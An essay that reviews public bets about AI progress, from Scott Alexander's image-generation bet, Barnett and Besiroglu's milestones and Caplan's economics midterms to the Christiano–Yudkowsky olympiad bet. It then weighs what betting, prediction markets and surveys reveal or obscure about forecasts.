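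In June 2022 Scott Alexander predicted that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, usually drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. When someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Vitor, one of Alexander's commenters, replied that truly solving this seemed "AI-complete" (roughly, that it would take human-level AI) and offered to bet.

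Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give the best image model five prompts and have it make ten images for each. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular", and lose $100 otherwise. Gwern Branwen would judge if they disagreed.

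Three months later Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. He had replaced the people in the prompts with robots because Imagen would not draw people, and he counted one robot as a farmer largely because it wore a hat. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge employs people to label data for AI developers, had his staff grade the same pictures. They accepted only one, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

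| When | Model | Prompts passed | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same images | 1 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 | A forum user |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3, probably the same images | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander |

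In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) still found the images beautiful but inaccurate. The forum user's count comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. By June 2025 the exact count hardly affected the result. Branwen ruled that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted a doubtful basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. No public response from Vitor has turned up.

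Although a picture had to be correct in every detail to pass, Alexander counted three passes and Surge counted one from the same images. The rule allowing ten images per prompt was generous. A model that got a picture right only one time in ten would have had about a 65% chance of passing each prompt and a 77% chance of winning the bet. Alexander later agreed that the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, which sometimes succeeded by coincidence. ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than the terms required.

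Marcus complained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had gone after "a rando" and implied that he had answered Marcus too. Alexander reported in the blog's *Open Thread 390* that Marcus had also called the post a "straw man". One reader replied that Alexander and Vitor had agreed on a bet that captured their disagreement, and that Alexander didn't owe Marcus a response.

That is fair to the bet, but Alexander's post also used his win to argue that "real understanding" is just the matching of deeper patterns. The bet couldn't test this, because Marcus could accept that AI draws the raven correctly and still deny that it understands anything. Even Vitor could hold to his view, since he spoke of "truly solving" the problem and Alexander admitted that ChatGPT 4o failed on a more crowded picture.

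### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a forum post claimed that there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Matthew Barnett, who later studied AI trends at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tamay Besiroglu listed seven milestones:

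- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams;
- a single training run on hardware worth $1 billion, or an equally extreme amount of computing;
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- more than 80% on competition-level programming problems;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a robot that can reliably wash dishes and put them away;
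- a self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by 1 January 2026. They also offered a 2030 version in which the other side would risk $3 for every $1 it could win. Two people took up the offer.

Readers pointed out that the bet didn't contradict the post it was answering. Someone who believed in a 30% chance of danger had no obvious reason to take a bet that was worth taking only with a 50% or 75% chance of winning. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them likely. The original poster, persuaded at least about the tone, retracted the post as unconstructive and praised the bet as a model of specific, constructive dialogue. Another reader objected that Barnett and Besiroglu had given no arguments, and thought that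 people who expect slow progress can look calm and virtuous by offering bets that the other side has little reason to accept.

The side betting on longer timelines then conceded early. By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, nearly three years before the deadline, and Besiroglu did so in December 2023. Barnett wrote that the bet had been "really bad in hindsight". The MMLU trend already pointed to scores above 90% within a few years, and the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, fast enough to reach the second milestone before 2026. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said his timelines had been too long and he had not thought carefully about the milestones.

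AI later met one of the seven milestones at the 2025 olympiad. No formal count of the others at the deadline has turned up, so the two men may have paid for a bet they hadn't technically lost. Their concession also doesn't show that the alarming post was right. Barnett moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, a large change, but still much later than the post's three to seven years.

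He had also learned enough to change sides, and in January 2023, two months after he realised he would probably lose his earlier bet, he bet on AI against Bryan Caplan.

### Caplan's midterms

Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, wrote that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm. He and Barnett bet $500 on how well AI would do on his exams, and Barnett paid in advance. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may try each exam once. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A- on at least five.

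Caplan marks the exams that determine whether he owes money, so Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or another economist both men accept, who can throw out an unfair exam and replace it with an older one. If more than four exams are thrown out, the bet is cancelled.

Within three months GPT-4 had taken the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He first suspected that the model had trained on his published answers, but knowledgeable friends told him it hadn't. He later tried an exam from autumn 2023, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90.

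Caplan refused to concede after the first A because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If an AI's chance of an A is the same and independent for each exam, his figure implies that he put that chance at about 90%. This was a striking change from three months earlier, when he had spoken of mass hysteria. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the exam himself and also gave it an A, but he thought the margin was too small to be sure of winning the bet. No later concession from Caplan has turned up, and the terms don't require one before 2029.

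### A bet for credit

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, but they ended up betting on a much narrower question. Christiano set it out in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. The IMO gives the world's best high-school mathematicians six problems over two days. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%.

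No money was at stake. The two men bet "epistemic credit", which depends on how much probability each had given to what actually happened:

- if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit;
- if none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits.

One bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor doubles his weight relative to Christiano's, so a reader who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano first recommended this update, then softened his recommendation because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

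In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

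The wording could easily have caused a dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest. If the first gold-level model had appeared in the autumn, after the contest, each man could have claimed to be right. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued about whether a newer model could qualify by being tested on the 2024 papers, until Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest. The formal challenge the two men had borrowed also required the AI to be open-source. Neither winning model met that condition, but Yudkowsky had objected to it at the start and Christiano evidently didn't insist on it.

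Christiano wrote down in advance how losing would change his mind, which few bettors do. An early gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. He also listed what a loss wouldn't show, since the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It is unclear whether he made those changes in 2025, because no post from him about them has turned up.

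Another of his forecasts held up. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and both models failed to solve the hardest one in 2025.

Marcus has another bet, with Nathan Young, on the progress of Waymo's robotaxis against Tesla's, which runs until 31 December 2026. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025), eight forecasters in late 2025 gave Marcus a 66% chance of winning and Young 27%, with the remaining 8% or so on "other".

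### What betting made clearer

In 2012 Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit", because people should expect to lose money on it only if they exaggerate. Suppose a pundit claims to be 90% sure of something but privately thinks the probability is 60%. If she bets at the odds her claim implies, she puts up $90 to win $10 and expects to lose 0.4 × $90 − 0.6 × $10 = $30. In general, the expected loss is the total pot multiplied by the gap between the probability she claims and the one she believes.

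Betting discourages exaggeration only if the odds match the claim. If the same pundit bets $50 at even odds, she expects to gain $10 however much she exaggerates. Alexander and Vitor bet at even odds, as did Caplan and Barnett, and Barnett and Besiroglu in the version for 2026. Those bets would have deterred someone who privately thought the claim unlikely, but not someone who thought it merely probable and sounded certain. Christiano and Yudkowsky risked no money but recorded more about their beliefs, because they published probabilities.

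The sums were also small. Hardly anyone would choose their words more carefully for three years to avoid losing $100. Alexander's real stake in September 2022 was his reputation with his readers, and their reaction, together with Surge's marking, made him withdraw.

The dates and criteria seem to have done more good than the money. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised Marcus in July 2026 for making falsifiable predictions, even though they had proved poor. The praise is meaningful because forecasters can avoid a poor record by never making predictions that can be checked. Caplan's mistake is easy to see because he named the exam and the grade, and Barnett found the flaws in his own reasoning by reviewing his milestones one at a time.

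People can get these benefits without betting. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed predictions she had published in mid-January with no opponent and no stake. By early March she knew that one of them, about the length of software tasks AI could complete, was too conservative. She thought another had failed, but when she reread it, she found the wording more ambiguous than she had assumed. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, likewise recalled that in 2021 he had predicted a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

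Having an opponent adds something to a forecast, because two people have to agree on what they disagree about. Christiano and Yudkowsky found this surprisingly hard. They looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky said he had named several events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. None became a bet. The remaining question they could settle was about the olympiad, though Christiano said it had little to do with their deeper disagreement. When the result came in, one reader said he had lost track of what the disagreement was about.

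### What the bets hid

People choose whether to bet and what to bet on, so a winning record can be misleading. An Econlib post on Caplan's record of 20 wins and no losses noted that the odds against calling 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one. The post presented the record as impressive, partly because so few public intellectuals report 20 bets. But someone who accepts only bets he has a 95% chance of winning will win 20 in a row about 36% of the time. Choosing such bets is a useful skill, but it may not help much with forecasting something unprecedented.

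Before GPT-4 came out, a commenter on Caplan's exam bet objected that if 95% of new technologies disappoint, a person who always predicts disappointment will nearly always be right but will miss every technology that matters. In a bettor's record, each of those misses counts as one loss, however important the technology turns out to be.

Betting may also make people slower to change their minds. Caplan (2016) wrote a post about a bet on unemployment that he had won against the economist Tyler Cowen. In the comments, one reader suggested that a bet locks people into a position because they want to look consistent. Another pointed out that the odds only required Cowen to think he had more than a 9% chance of being right, so losing was no great embarrassment. The bets on AI give little support to the first reader's suggestion. Barnett and Besiroglu paid early, and Caplan announced his surprise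 at once, though he kept the bet open.

Some distortion comes from headlines. Two of Marcus's offers to Musk appeared under headlines that gave the stakes, $500,000 and $10 million, but no task that AI would have to perform. Alexander's 2022 headline was more misleading, because anyone who saw it and missed the correction would have believed for almost three years that AI had passed a test it was still failing. These are only examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often readers get the wrong idea.

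A single threshold also hides most of the progress on either side of it. By Surge's count, image models went from satisfying one prompt to satisfying two between 2022 and 2024, but under the bet both results meant only that Alexander hadn't won yet. For the olympiad, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the American team, which run from about 5 for easy problems to 50 for the hardest. The five problems that AI models solved in 2025 were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. A year earlier, Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 but got only a silver medal. Its result therefore counted as a failure under the bet and the 2025 result counted as a success, although AlphaProof had solved a harder problem than any that the 2025 models solved.

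Epoch AI concluded that the 2025 gold showed little beyond better reliability, since each model had one attempt and made no logical errors in the five proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* took the result much more seriously, because general-purpose language models had won it without tools, whereas AlphaProof was built for mathematics. Both readings are reasonable and don't really conflict. But the bet's terms mentioned neither the difficulty of the problems nor the generality of the model, so these facts, the most interesting ones about the result, had no effect on who won.

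The losers took defeat better than the Ehrlich case might suggest. Caplan blamed his base rates and Barnett blamed his own reasoning. Neither blamed the wording of the bet, and Christiano accepted a result even though he could have disputed the wording. The worst argument about wording began when Alexander, who eventually won, claimed victory too soon. But this group is small and unusual. Most of these bettors wrote for readers who admire people for admitting mistakes, and someone with a public following to protect might behave differently.

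It is harder to tell whether onlookers learn anything. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reports that Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the bet, asked his opponent how winning such bets could be turned into "people actually updating". No study of AI wagers that answers his question has turned up. In the four bets with a result or a clear favourite, the side that expected faster progress won or is favoured, and a sceptic could learn something from that. But all four began within a year of each other and concerned tests that language or image models were about to get much better at, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. During the same period, people who predicted AGI itself by 2025 were wrong.

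### Bets, markets and surveys

Two people who bet against each other can both be badly wrong. Yudkowsky beat Christiano on the olympiad, but he had given a gold medal only a 16% chance, against Christiano's 8%. A Manifold market on their bet opened soon after the post, and one reader said he had pushed its price down from 58% to 40%. By Christiano's measure, a 40% forecast beats Yudkowsky's by 1.3 bits, more than the 1 bit by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. The market was new and thin, and its accuracy may have been partly luck. Still, readers who looked only at the two famous bettors' forecasts would have thought the sensible range was 8% to 16%.

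The same comparison is useful for Marcus and Brundage. In January 2025, 54 Metaculus forecasters collectively gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning and Marcus 83%. A reader who knew only the two men's positions might have guessed that informed opinion was evenly divided, but most forecasters were much closer to Marcus. That forecast is now old and predates the year's successes in mathematics. No later figure has turned up.

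A forecast by many people still depends on the exact question they are asked. Traders had given a 62% chance that Surge would award Alexander the image bet by the end of 2023, and some were furious when it didn't. They had been forecasting how strictly Chen would judge as well as how fast AI would progress. Before the 2025 olympiad, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets gave about 30% while Manifold gave 70%. Another trader thought the real-money markets probably required an open-source model.

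Metaculus's forecasts for AGI also depend on the criteria. One question is about when a "weakly general" AI will exist, and its tests include a fairly easy Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Another, about the first general AI system, requires passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car from instructions. Forecasters have expected the second system several years after the first. A newspaper that reports a Metaculus date for AGI has to choose one of these questions, as a bettor has to choose a version of Legg's definition.

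Markets can also keep trading after a bet is over. In February 2025, more than a year after both Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded, Manifold traders still gave them an 8% chance of having been right under the original terms, and gave Caplan 7%. These prices are more informative than the concessions, which show only that two men had given up. Prices can also be wrong. After an upset in a Wisconsin election, Fortune (2026) listed two other recent races in which candidates with about a 75% chance had lost. Two such results prove little, since one in four candidates at that price should lose.

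No known study compares wagers on AI with markets or surveys on the same questions. The evidence is anecdotal, and a good comparison would need dozens of bets whose questions were also put to markets and surveys in identical wording. Without one, the case for trusting a market over a pair of bettors rests mostly on the general advantage of having more people who can correct one another.

Bettors can also make the survey part of the bet. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 this way. He had bet that two years of new evidence would not move polls of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, towards the theory that the virus that causes COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. A similar bet on AGI could ask whether a panel of experts will say in 2030 that it exists, so the bettors would not need to find a single arbiter they both trust.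 Making the bet public might bias the result, however, and Alexander kept his terms secret until the end because of that concern.
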